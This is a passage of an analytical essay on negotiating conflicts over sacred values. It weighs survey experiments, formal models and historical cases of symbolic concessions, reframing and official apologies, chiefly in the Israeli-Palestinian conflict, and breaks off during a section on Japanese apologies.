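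Niazi (2026), in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, warns against generalising from these scans because the researchers chose participants for their extreme views. Neither study included a comparison group of people with ordinary views. Hamid and colleagues left one out deliberately because they wanted to compare sacred and non-sacred values within the same people. The group's research with frontline combatants, which Pretus and colleagues cite as agreeing with their own results, has a similar limitation. Studying people who have already taken up arms can show why committed fighters keep fighting, but not how common such commitment is. Neither scanning study tested whether a symbolic concession from an opponent would change participants' answers.

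Atran's 2025 essay *What Sustains Wars* looks for signs of commitment in the history of war instead. He argues that governments count weapons and neglect the will to fight. For example, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, General Scott Berrier, told Congress in 2022 that his doubts about Ukraine's will to resist Russia had been "a bad assessment". Atran makes a good case that commitment affects what people do in war. But a strong will to fight is much easier to identify once you know who held out, and several of his examples are famous last stands.

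Two of Atran's examples bear on whether sacred values give way when the alternative is bad. In late May 1940, British planners expected to rescue only 30,000 to 50,000 troops from Dunkirk, yet the War Cabinet decided not to negotiate with Germany. This is the opposite of what the pseudo-sacred view predicts, although Atran mentions the rival explanation that Britain didn't trust Germany to keep a deal. Abraham Lincoln's conduct fits the pseudo-sacred view better. He believed he had a "sacred duty" to end slavery, but he put saving the Union first early in the Civil War and insisted on abolition later, when the Union was winning.

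### From the public to its leaders

Experiments suggest that surveys of the public are a reasonable guide to how leaders react, even though leaders know more about a dispute and will take the blame if a peace deal fails. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for the number of tests, he found a significant difference between the two groups' responses to the treatment in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%).

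A preregistered re-analysis by Guntermann and Lenz (2022), *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, makes this less reassuring. The main result survived most of their checks, but few of the treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the groups will look alike whether or not they think alike. The two groups differed in their responses to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites.

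Those higher figures probably exaggerate the gap. Some treatments pass the significance test among elites because the elites sampled happened to react unusually strongly, and those treatments also tend to show a large difference from the public. The true figure is probably between 12% and 63%, a range too wide to be much help in planning a negotiation.

Evidence on whether leaders respond like ordinary people is also mixed. In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. In the 2007 interviews, Middle Eastern leaders reacted to money much as the absolutists did but, unlike them, treated symbolic concessions as only a beginning. There were too few interviews to tell whether this difference came from the leaders' responsibilities or from the chance to give a longer answer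 than a survey allows.

Leaders also have to guess what their public will accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If leaders in a dispute over holy land similarly overestimate public opposition to a compromise, accurate surveys could make them more willing to offer one, even if the surveys are a poor guide to what the leaders themselves want.

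### From one conflict to others

The experiments on money and symbolic concessions described so far all come from one network of collaborators. The larger Iranian survey is the closest to a replication in another conflict, but Atran worked on both that survey and the Israeli-Palestinian experiments. It reproduced the backfire effect for nuclear energy, but the parallel survey on nuclear weapons did not, and neither tested a symbolic concession. The experimental evidence that such concessions calm absolutists therefore comes from Israelis and Palestinians, whose dispute has lasted for generations and killed many people on both sides. It is hard to know whether an apology would do more or less in a less deadly dispute.

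These experiments also predate the routine use of preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned tests before collecting data. A preregistered replication by an independent team would be worth more than another survey by the original group.

A particular reason to want one is that a related finding about protected values has not held up consistently. Earlier studies found that people with protected values object more to causing harm than to allowing it, so they might let 20 species die out rather than wipe out two to save the 20. Baron and Leshner found a weak version of this pattern, but Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin did not find it in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*.

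A replication would need to be large. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. If a symbolic concession reduces the share of absolutist students who are intensely angry from 16% to 9%, as in the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 350 absolutists to read each version of the deal to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 2007 student experiment had about 130 per version.

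## Why might a gesture with no material value change an outcome?

In the 2007 experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry about deals whose practical terms had not changed. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why such gestures might work. A gesture might match one side's sacrifice with the other's, show that the other side is sincere, repair a group's damaged standing or moral image, or make it easier to win support for a deal at home. If it works in either of the first two ways, negotiators need a gesture that involves a sacrifice by someone, but if it works in either of the other two, a painless one might do just as well.

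### Matched sacrifice

Ginges and colleagues predicted their result from people's sense of fairness. They expected people to mind giving up something sacred less if the other side suffered a similar loss, even if they gained nothing practical from that loss. A settler who is offered money for the West Bank sees a taboo trade-off. If the Palestinians give up the right of return, the same settler may see something closer to a tragic trade-off, in which both sides lose something sacred.

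This stretches the idea of a tragic trade-off a little. The hospital manager in Tetlock's story cares about both boys, whereas a settler may be delighted if the right of return disappeared. Some concessions also give the listeners something they hold sacred. When Israel recognises the legitimacy of the right of return, for example, refugees gain support for their own claim, so their reaction may depend little on what Israel has lost.

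Eswaran and Neary (2018), in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods*, turn the idea of mutual sacrifice into a formal model. Two groups want the same land and neither will take money for it. They can fight over it or let a mediator divide it, but before they can negotiate, each government has to spend effort on softening its own people's core values. If the governments spend K_A and K_B, the probability of negotiation is

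P = 1 − e^(−λ × min(K_A, K_B))

Here λ measures how easily such campaigns change minds, and "min" is the smaller of the two efforts. A government that does more than its rival therefore wastes the extra effort.

Each side gains from negotiating because it avoids the effort of fighting. With an even-handed mediator, the groups get the same shares of the land as they would have won in a war. A government will try to change minds only if peace saves it at least 1/λ units of effort.

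Suppose the land is worth 100 to each side, a unit of effort costs each side 1, and λ is 0.05, so the governments have a reason to campaign for compromise only if peace would save each side at least 20 units. If their armies are equally effective, each side would put 25 units into a war, so both governments have a reason to campaign, and the chance of negotiation is at best 20%. If one army is nine times as effective as the other, the result of a war is so predictable that each side would put in only 9 units. Peace would then save too little for either government to campaign for compromise.

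A biased mediator can also prevent talks. In the example with equal armies, talks are possible only if the mediator gives each side between 40% and 60% of the weight. For an ordinary good, neither a biased mediator nor unequal armies would prevent a deal, because in the model any saving makes a deal worthwhile.

The model may also explain why the leaders interviewed in 2006 and 2007 each wanted the other side to speak first. A government that moves alone ends up worse off, so both may do nothing even though both would benefit from moving together. Eswaran and Neary focus on the most favourable outcome, in which the two governments move together.

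Their historical examples are less convincing. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, broke with the principle of Arab solidarity by going to Israel in 1977, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. In 1993 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised Israel, and Israel recognised the PLO as the Palestinians' representative, but their negotiations failed at Camp David in 2000. Eswaran and Neary attribute the failure to a low λ. But they have no independent measure of λ, so they could explain any failure this way. The model also assumes that sacrifices have to be mutual, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

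### Costly signals

A **costly signal** is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose more than it gained by doing it. Suppose a sincere government would gain 6 from a peace deal because it wants lasting peace, while an insincere one would gain 3 because it only wants time to rearm. To get the deal, either government has to make an apology that reduces its support at home by 4. The sincere government apologises because it still gains 2 overall, but the insincere one doesn't because it would lose 1. Anyone who hears the apology can therefore conclude that the government is sincere.

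The apology distinguishes the two governments only when the loss from making it is between 3 and 6. If the loss were only 2, both would apologize and the apology would reveal nothing. If it were 7, neither would apologize.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this logic to mistrust between states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. In a later book, he argued that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other.

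Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. "Benign" players earned the most when both players cooperated, and "hostile" players earned the most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them, so cooperating in the first round could be cheap or expensive.

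At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. About half of all players were benign, so a cooperative move was only weak evidence that the player who made it was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but they were much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

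However, Kydd was too optimistic about deep mistrust. When players knew that their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. This is discouraging for enemies who have fought for generations, although they may not behave like students playing for a dollar a round.

The people who most need convincing may be the hardest to convince. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs in response to a costly signal, so the signals drove opinion further apart.

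Making a gesture publicly adds another risk. In the formal model from *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a public gesture that succeeds builds confidence and can lock in peace, but one that fails makes later audiences sceptical and prolongs the stalemate. The paper therefore recommends private channels unless the public is ready to forgive after a single success.

A gesture can signal sincerity even if a sincere government gives up little by making it, as long as an insincere government would give up much more. Signalling theory can seem to conflict with the common advice to offer things that matter little to you and a lot to the other side, because an insincere government could also make an apology that requires little sacrifice. But suppose that a sincere government loses 1 by renouncing a claim to territory, because it had no plans to pursue the claim, and an insincere government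 loses 5, because it did. With the same gains as before, the sincere government comes out 5 ahead and the insincere one 2 behind, so only the sincere government benefits from renouncing the claim.

The common advice is therefore safe if an insincere party would lose a lot by making the gesture. This may not be true of an apology for an old wrong, because a government planning another war can still apologize for the last one without giving up much.

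### What victims and perpetrators need

The psychologists Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler attribute the effect of gestures to how they change people's sense of who they are. In their **needs-based model**, victims feel powerless and want to regain standing and control, while perpetrators feel morally inferior and want others to accept them as decent people. An apology helps victims partly because it gives them the power to decide whether to forgive.

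Shnabel, Nadler and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Promoting Reconciliation Through the Satisfaction of the Emotional Needs*, using the 1956 Kefar Kasem killings, in which Israeli border police shot dead 43 Arab civilians. 62 Israeli Jews and 60 Israeli Arabs read two short statements online, supposedly from speeches that members of the other group had given on the 50th anniversary. The empowering statement affirmed the readers' right to be strong, proud and in control of their own future. The accepting statement called them brothers and expressed understanding of their pain. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much each statement increased their willingness to reconcile.

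A second experiment, with 56 Germans and 65 Israeli Jews, used similar statements about the Holocaust, which put Jews in the role of victims.

| Readers | Role | Willingness after empowering message | Willingness after accepting message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Arabs | Victims | 3.59 | 3.31 |
| Israeli Jews | Perpetrators | 3.17 | 3.63 |
| Israeli Jews | Victims | 3.47 | 3.05 |
| Germans | Perpetrators | 3.03 | 3.63 |

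Jewish participants preferred different messages in the two experiments, so the results probably reflect a group's role more than its culture. Pesin Michael, Shnabel and Ditlmann (2024) found the same pattern in a preregistered experiment in which 293 Israeli Jews judged messages from Germans. Participants reminded of Israeli wrongs against Palestinians found the accepting messages more conciliatory, while those reminded of Nazi persecution preferred the empowering ones.

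These experiments are good evidence that the content of a gesture matters, but weaker evidence that gestures work. In the 2009 experiments, everyone read both messages. Without a comparison group that read neither, we don't know whether either message made people more willing to reconcile than they already were. Participants also didn't have to accept a painful compromise afterwards. Shnabel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which apologies from groups, unlike those from individuals, did not promote forgiveness.

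Another difficulty is that both sides in a long conflict often see themselves as the real victims, and Shnabel and colleagues accept that this is true of Jews and Arabs. If so, both will want their rights acknowledged and neither will care much about being forgiven. This fits the leaders' demands in the 2007 interviews fairly well, since no leader asked for understanding.

Shnabel and colleagues also suspect, though they did not test it, that a mediator cannot supply these messages. An American president can promise Israelis and Palestinians money, but respect from the United States may not make up for contempt from an enemy.

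### Getting a deal past the public

A leader may privately want a deal but be unable to get it past voters, a parliament or a party. A gesture from the other side can help by giving the leader something to show for the compromise. "They have finally admitted what they did" may be easier to defend than "they have paid us", even if the leader doesn't care about the admission.

Whether money helps a deal get ratified depends on how many people are absolutists. Suppose adding money raises support by 10 percentage points among non-absolutists and lowers it by 10 among absolutists. These effect sizes are invented, but the shares of absolutists in the table below are roughly those of the settlers (46%) and refugees (over 80%) in the 2007 experiments. The table also includes a hypothetical gesture that raises support by 5 points among absolutists and has no effect on anyone else.

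| Added to the deal | Change in support if 46% are absolutists | Change in support if 80% are absolutists |
|---|---|---|
| Money | +0.8 | −6 |
| Gesture | +2.3 | +4 |
| Both, if their effects add up | +3.1 | −2 |

In this example money stops helping once more than half of the public are absolutists.

The effect of offering money also depends on who decides. Settlers are a small part of the Israeli electorate, and absolutists are presumably less common among other voters. Money could therefore help a deal win an Israeli referendum while making settlers angrier, and some of them might then resist the deal violently.

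Opinion polls suggest that recognition could win over many voters. Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017), a joint poll, found that unilateral recognition of each side's national claims was one of the most effective additions to a two-state deal. The Times of Israel's *Peace prospects faltering, poll finds recognition could change minds* reports that a third of the Israeli Jews who at first rejected a deal said they would change their minds if it included Palestinian recognition of Jewish holy sites in the West Bank. The share who actually would is probably smaller, because it is easy to say so to an interviewer.

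The government making the gesture has to consider its own public. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research tested pairs of incentives in another joint poll. Three pairs made a majority of Israeli Jews more likely to support a detailed two-state deal, but none did so for a majority of Palestinians. Leaders can risk their lives as well as votes. Egyptian extremists assassinated Sadat in 1981, after he had made peace with Israel.

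A small gesture can limit this risk by letting leaders test the public's reaction before they commit themselves, as China did when it invited American table tennis players in 1971.

### Telling the explanations apart

Famous cases do not help much in choosing between these explanations. Sadat's visit to Israel did him serious harm, broke with a core Arab value, treated Israel as a legitimate state and gave its prime minister, Menachem Begin, something to show Israeli voters. All four explanations therefore predict that the visit would help.

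They make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the gesture:

| Change | Matched sacrifice | Costly signal | Needs-based model | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gesture costs its maker nothing | Stops working | Stops working | Still works | Still works if voters like it |
| A mediator forces the other side to make it | Still works | Stops working | Probably works less well | Still works if voters like it |
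| Only the leaders hear it | Works on the leaders | Works on the leaders | Works on the leaders | Stops working |
| It offers victims sympathy instead of respect | No difference | No difference | Works less well | Depends on voters |

The symbolic concessions in the 2007 experiments did not seem to raise confidence that a deal would hold. This is some evidence against the signalling explanation, though not decisive, because a sincere enemy might still fail to control its own extremists. In one of the settler experiments, however, Palestinians "would be required to" recognise the Jewish people's right to the land under the deal. A forced statement is very weak evidence of sincerity, so if it calmed settlers, it probably worked for another reason. The main article does not give a separate result for that version.

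*War and Reconciliation*, by William Long and Peter Brecke, uses historical evidence to compare a signalling explanation of reconciliation with one based on forgiveness. According to the book's description on Schweitzer Online, reconciliation between states led to lasting peace when the two sides exchanged concessions that were costly, novel, voluntary and irrevocable. Forgiveness mattered within countries but not between them.

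The sample is tiny, however. A *Book Review* in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* points out that only eight of the 53 wars between states provided usable evidence. Relations appeared to improve in five of the eight, and the other three were ambiguous. The review adds that Germany's openness about its crimes in the Second World War closely resembles the forgiveness process that supposedly doesn't happen between states.

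In a better test, researchers would show absolutists the same Israeli apology but tell some, chosen at random, that Israel had offered it freely and others that a mediator had insisted on it. They could also randomly vary whether the apology was described as popular in Israel, then ask separately whether it made Israel seem more trustworthy, the deal fairer and the Palestinians more respected.

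## How can a sacred value be reframed without being given up?

While a symbolic concession comes from the other side, reframing is often done by a side's own leaders, who have to persuade their followers that a deal is compatible with what they hold sacred. Atran and Axelrod argue that this is possible because people hold firmly to a sacred value but are more flexible about what it requires in practice.

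People can change their minds about what a commandment forbids or allows without renouncing it. Many Americans revere "Thou shalt not kill", for example, but conservatives often take it to forbid abortion and allow the death penalty, while liberals often take it to forbid the death penalty and allow abortion. Orthodox and Reform Jews in Jerusalem agree that the Sabbath is holy but argue about whether God allows driving on it.

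Holy places leave less room for reframing. Clarke (2010) points out in *Reframing Sacred Values and Making Political Compromises* that a group that calls a place holy is usually also saying it will not give up control of it. One way around this is to redraw the boundaries of the place. Israeli leaders expanded the idea of "The Land" to justify holding Gaza, and later narrowed it to justify leaving. Atran and Axelrod suggest that Palestinians could similarly come to understand Jerusalem, which they call "The Holy", as its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount. Israel might then accept a Palestinian capital there.

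Gibson argues that sacredness lies in people's minds rather than in objects, so people can transfer it from one object to another. A congregation can move out of its church, and the building can become a restaurant, without anyone's faith changing. But some people are attached to one particular object. The psychologist Douglas Medin has offered people an exact replica of their wedding ring and a significant amount of cash in exchange for the original. Atran and Axelrod report that most refuse, and that those who accept are usually getting divorced or come from cultures in which rings do not symbolise marriage. Many Palestinians may likewise feel that a capital in the suburbs cannot replace one in the city itself.

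### Dropping or redefining a claim

Atran and Axelrod list several techniques for negotiators. Two, showing respect and apologising, are closer to symbolic concessions than to reframing. The others change what a value requires, when it requires it or whom it is directed against.

The easiest claims to drop should be those that leaders already doubt in private, like the falsehoods Hamas and Israel would have renounced in the exchange Atran's team tried in 2007. Even this can be slow. John Alderdice, a mediator in Northern Ireland, told Atran it took nine years there. In 2017 Hamas published a new statement of principles, which left out the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* and said its conflict was with Zionism rather than Jews. But Hamas did not repeal its old covenant, and the Israeli government called the new document an attempt to fool the world.

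Leaders can also keep a phrase but change its meaning, a flexibility that diplomats use when they write vague treaties. Atran and Axelrod's main example is "unconditional surrender", which the United States had promised its people and allies it would demand from Japan. Many American officials wanted to execute Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal, but the Japanese regarded him with religious awe. The anthropologists Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, among others, advised that the Japanese would be less likely to fight to the death if the United States spared him. According to Atran and Axelrod, the United States then reinterpreted its demand by making clear that the emperor could keep his title and liberty.

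The American assurance was less clear. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and did not mention the Emperor. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later, and the United States bombed Nagasaki the day after that. On 10 August, Japan offered to surrender if the Emperor kept his powers as sovereign. The Americans replied that he would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. This implied that the Emperor would remain in place under Allied orders, but did not promise that he would keep his throne. Japan accepted on 14 August.

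Historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to the surrender, and whether an earlier assurance would have ended the war sooner. The wording probably helped, because the Emperor's position was the only condition in Japan's offer. But Japan made that offer after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, so the case is weak evidence that a reinterpretation would work without such pressure.

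### Putting a goal off

People can postpone a sacred goal indefinitely without giving it up. Stalin did this in the 1920s when he gave communism in one country priority over world revolution. Atran and Axelrod discuss whether a *hudna*, a truce for a limited period, could do the same for Hamas. Hamas's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yasin, offered Israel a ten-year hudna in return for a full withdrawal from the territories captured in 1967 and a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. At various times he said it could be renewable for 30, 40 or 100 years, but would never amount to recognising Israel. Ahmed Yousef, an adviser to the Hamas prime minister, told them there was no limit in principle to the number of renewals. A Hamas supporter could therefore live beside Israel for a lifetime without accepting its right to exist.

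Many Israelis think that a hudna would give Hamas time to prepare an attack. The historical model does not ease that fear, because Muhammad's ten-year treaty with the Quraysh tribe in 628 lasted about two years. He took Mecca after allies of the Quraysh attacked allies of his. Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 made Israeli fears much harder to dismiss. But Israel had never accepted Yasin's terms, so nobody knows how Hamas would have behaved under them.

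People can also temporarily put one sacred value ahead of another. David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, accepted the partition of Palestine to get a state, although the plan left out Jerusalem and historical Judea. Late in life he argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza, which Atran and Axelrod take as a sign that a temporary ranking may become permanent.

Ben-Gurion initially held a different view. In 1937, after a British commission proposed partitioning the land, he wrote to his son that a state in part of it would be a beginning rather than an end. Arab leaders rejected the UN's partition plan in 1947, and Israel came out of the war that followed with more territory than the plan had given it, including West Jerusalem.

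A leader can defend either the hudna or partition at home by saying that the claim has only been postponed, but the other side worries for the same reason.

### Choosing whom to hold responsible

The remaining technique is to change who gets the blame. In the winter of 2008, militants in Hamas-controlled Gaza were firing rockets into Israel, and the Israeli government held both Hamas and its rival Fateh responsible. Atran and Axelrod point out that it could have blamed only Hamas and its allies in Gaza. Israel would have lost whatever pressure Fateh could put on Hamas, but it would have protected its understandings with Fateh, which kept attacks from the West Bank relatively low.

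This could make talks possible with the part of an enemy that wants them. But it is more a judgement about who can stop the rockets than a way of reframing a sacred value, and Atran and Axelrod call it mainly a matter of strategic analysis.

### Experiments on reframing

Atran and Axelrod chose their cases after the fact and did not count the times leaders tried to reframe a value and failed. Even among the cases they chose, only the Japanese one ended in terms both sides accepted. Fighting in Gaza halted the 2007 exchange, Israel never agreed to Yasin's hudna, partition led to war, and the change of blame was only a suggestion. Experiments are a better test, because they can compare people who hear a new framing with similar people who don't.

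Tetlock found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone has redescribed it as a tragic one. The manager in his hospital story, for instance, might explain that the equipment he wants to buy instead of paying for Johnny's treatment would save other children. Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister who withdrew from Gaza in 2005, apparently missed a similar chance. A member of the US National Security Council told Atran's team that Sharon regretted berating the Gaza settlers for wasting Israel's money and endangering its soldiers, and realised too late that he should have called them Zionist heroes making yet another sacrifice. This account is second-hand, and Sharon never tried the reframing, so we can't tell whether it would have made the settlers more willing to leave.

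Money can change the framing for the worse. Gibson describes a Swiss survey in which the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they would accept a toxic waste site in their community. Half agreed, but only a quarter did when the question included a large payment. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that people saw the payment as a bribe, which displaced their sense of civic duty. The survey supports the backfire effect with evidence from outside Atran's group.

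Psychologists have done more work on **moral reframing**, which means arguing for a policy from the audience's moral values instead of one's own. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) builds on earlier evidence that American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. Its analysis of 232 newspaper opinion pieces on the environment found more talk of harm and care than of any other moral concern.

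Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. One described the destruction of nature and urged people to protect it. Another, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of garbage, described how contaminated nature had become and urged people to purify it. The third was a history of neckties. The purity message largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

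That is a striking result for one short text, but the sample contained few strong conservatives. The average participant scored 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Feinberg and Willer's "more conservative" participants were one standard deviation above this, at about 4.4, barely to the right of centre.

Later results are mixed. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (Cavdar, Tepe and colleagues, 2025) partly reproduced the finding with 699 Turkish speakers. A message about sanctity made the conservatives among them more favourable to protecting the environment. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) reported two American experiments with 4,138 people, in which a presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform won more support by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition than by appealing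 to equality and social justice.

But Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, found no such benefit in a preregistered study of 705 Americans. Messages about loyalty, authority or purity narrowed the political gap no more than an ordinary environmental message did. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, also failed, in two studies, to reproduce the finding in favour of patriotic appeals from *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016).

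The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Feinberg and Willer. It tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. According to an online summary of the study, the purity message raised concern about climate change the most, by 2.47 points. However, persuasiveness varied little between the parties. If a purity message moves Democrats about as much as Republicans, it probably isn't working by matching conservative values.

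The results may be weak partly because researchers guess people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) instead measured each person's most important moral value, in three experiments with 3,455 people. Most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. A climate message based on a person's actual top value helped modestly, but a message based on the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. But in *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), a study of 715 Americans, a matched message did no better, although people rated a mismatched one as less effective. Both studies give mediators a reason to ask people what they hold sacred before appealing to it.

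None of these experiments asked anyone to compromise a sacred value in a violent conflict. Supporting a recycling law is much easier than accepting a border through Jerusalem. The closest warning comes from *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation on messages to conservative Christians about safe sex education and COVID-19 boosters. It suggests that reframing can sometimes make people angrier and more inclined to argue back when they oppose something out of moral conviction.

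### Is reframing manipulation or delay?

A leader who reframes a value may be tricking followers into a deal they would reject if they understood it. People with much less at stake often have the same worry. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, found that some people supported using the technique because they thought it was effective, while others opposed it because they were concerned about integrity. Reframing may also just postpone the conflict, because followers who never gave up a claim can return to it when they are stronger.

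Gibson argues that a value is different from whatever represents it at the moment, so people can honestly compromise on the representation while keeping the value. He discusses a Mayan community in Mexico that believed felling trees would make stars fall from the sky. When it faced logging in its sacred forest, the community agreed to selective felling to keep as many stars in the sky as possible. Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni treat the compromise as a sign that the forest was only pseudo-sacred. Gibson replies that the Mayans had little power to refuse and were trying to limit what they still believed was a sacrilege.

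His other example is Uluru, a rock in central Australia that is sacred to the Anangu people. They got the title back from the federal government but leased the site to a conservation agency on the condition that tourists could still climb it. Gibson, writing in 2011, saw no sign that the Anangu had abandoned their beliefs, and in 2019 the climb closed permanently. Their claim survived the compromise and later led to a peaceful change. But both examples also support the objection, since people who accept a deal under duress may well want to reopen it.

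To avoid manipulation, Gibson wants negotiators to begin by asking each side what it means when it calls something sacred. The MIT negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind similarly advises them to treat interests and values separately, appeal to broader values that both sides share, and discuss the remaining differences openly. Gibson reports that such discussions about managing heritage sites took more time and money, partly because many people struggled to put their values into words, but produced more binding agreements. Managing a heritage site is much less contentious than dividing a homeland, but the advice still helps distinguish an honest reinterpretation from a trick. A reinterpretation is probably honest if a leader can explain it to both publics in the same words.

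Openness does not solve the problem of delay. Yousef said openly that a hudna would leave Hamas's refusal to recognise Israel intact, which would do little to reassure Israelis. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, thought a hudna could still allow dialogue if it banned preparations for an attack and did not rule out some form of recognition later. Hamas could keep its claim under those terms, but Israel's protection would not depend on how Hamas interpreted it.

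## When do official apologies improve relations between states?

Atran and Axelrod recommend that negotiators apologise for what they sincerely regret. Governments apologised 137 times between 2000 and 2022 for violating the rights of foreign citizens, compared with 69 times between 1947 and 1999. The effects of these apologies are harder to establish. People can be satisfied with an apology without forgiving the country that made it, and governments can improve relations even if their publics are neither satisfied nor forgiving.

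### What a full apology contains

A full apology names the wrong, accepts responsibility, expresses regret, offers repair and promises that the wrong will not happen again. In everyday life, most people just say sorry. Blatz, Day and Schryer (2014), in *Official Public Apology Effects on Victim Group Members' Evaluations*, note that official apologies often contain many or all of the possible parts, probably because they concern very severe harms. Nunney and Manstead (2021), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Intergroup Apologies*, cite a more detailed list of 13 components besides the apology itself, but the components that helped varied from study to study.

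Governments tend to weaken the parts of an apology that could expose them to lawsuits or anger their voters. In 2015, for example, Germany acknowledged that it had committed genocide against the Herero and Nama peoples in what is now Namibia. In 2021 it agreed to contribute €1.1 billion, but only as development aid, and it rejected legal responsibility. Many descendants of the victims did not accept the deal. A government can also express regret for an outcome without admitting fault, as the United States did in a 2001 letter to China after their aircraft collided.

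An apology with a complete text can still fail because of how a leader delivers it. According to *Reconciliation*, a Kuwaiti official dismissed Saddam Hussein's apology for invading Kuwait as disguised arrogance because Saddam had given a provocative speech in military uniform.

### West Germany and Israel

In March 1951 Israel asked the four powers occupying Germany for $1.5 billion in compensation, based on a cost of $3,000 for each of the 500,000 Holocaust survivors it had taken in. The Western powers would not collect the money, so Israel had to approach West Germany directly. Many Israelis thought any dealings with Germans were shameful, and their government wanted West Germany to express contrition publicly before they discussed money. David Horowitz, an Israeli finance official, told Chancellor Konrad Adenauer about this condition at a secret meeting in Paris that spring. Jewish representatives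 then commented on drafts of a speech, which Adenauer gave to the West German parliament on 27 September.

Adenauer said that "unspeakable crimes have been committed in the name of the German people" and that they called for moral and material amends. He offered to negotiate with Israel and with Jewish organisations, and described his government's legal and educational measures to prevent anti-Semitism. But he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. The speech clearly named the wrong and promised repair, but it was evasive about responsibility. A fuller admission would have been unpopular. In a survey that December, only 5% of West Germans said they felt guilty towards Jews, and 21% thought the Jews were partly responsible for what had happened to them.

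In December Adenauer also agreed in writing to use Israel's claim as the basis for negotiations. The Israeli parliament still had to approve the talks. On 7 January 1952, after a rally of about 15,000 people, Menachem Begin led protesters to the parliament building, where they threw stones through the windows. About 200 protesters and 140 police officers were injured. Opponents on the right and left argued that taking the money amounted to forgiving the Nazis. Parliament approved the talks two days later by 61 votes to 50.

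West Germany and Israel signed an agreement on 10 September 1952. West Germany would provide 3 billion marks (about $714 million), largely in goods, over 14 years. Adenauer needed the votes of the opposition Social Democrats to get it through the West German parliament.

Israel had asked for the money six months before the speech, so the speech did not create its interest in a deal. The country was in a deep economic crisis and short of foreign currency. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion also argued that the murderers should not inherit their victims' property, a reason that did not depend on German remorse.

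The speech met Israel's condition for direct talks and made it easier for Ben-Gurion to present the money as a debt instead of the price of forgiveness. This could have decided the vote. The motion would have failed if six of its 61 supporters had switched sides, though nobody knows whether the speech won over that many.

The 1952 reparations agreement between West Germany and Israel did not bring general forgiveness. Opponents of the deal sent Adenauer a parcel bomb that year, which killed a policeman, and the two countries did not establish diplomatic relations until 1965.

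### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan has apologised more often than West Germany had by the 1950s, and usually in plainer words. In 1993 its government acknowledged that the military had been involved in recruiting women, many of them Korean, for wartime brothels, and apologised to the women. In 1995 Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama offered a "heartfelt apology" for Japan's colonial rule and aggression. In 1998 Japan apologised to South Korea in a joint declaration. China also wanted a written apology but received only a written expression of remorse.

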